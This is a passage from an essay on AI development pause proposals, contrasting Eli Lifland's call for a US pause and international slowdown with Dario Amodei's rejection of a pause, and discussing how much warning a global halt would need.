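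Eli Lifland (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he doubts that measures within one country can make the risk very small.

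Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is also conditional, but it has no test or threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

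The two sides disagree more about how long safety work will take and whether rivals would respect an agreement than about the arithmetic. A cap, a longer wait and earlier safeguards might together provide much of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but if it takes ten years, no buffer on a company's own scale would provide nearly enough.

A worldwide halt would take time to arrange. Governments would have to negotiate it and find ways to detect cheating, and companies would need to know what to switch off. One critic of Anthropic's policy would ideally have stopped at about the level of ability expected in early 2027, but wanted to stop as soon as possible because nobody could arrange a global pause within a year. People who would rely on a halt therefore also need warning well before the danger, and probably much earlier than a company needs it to finish its filters.
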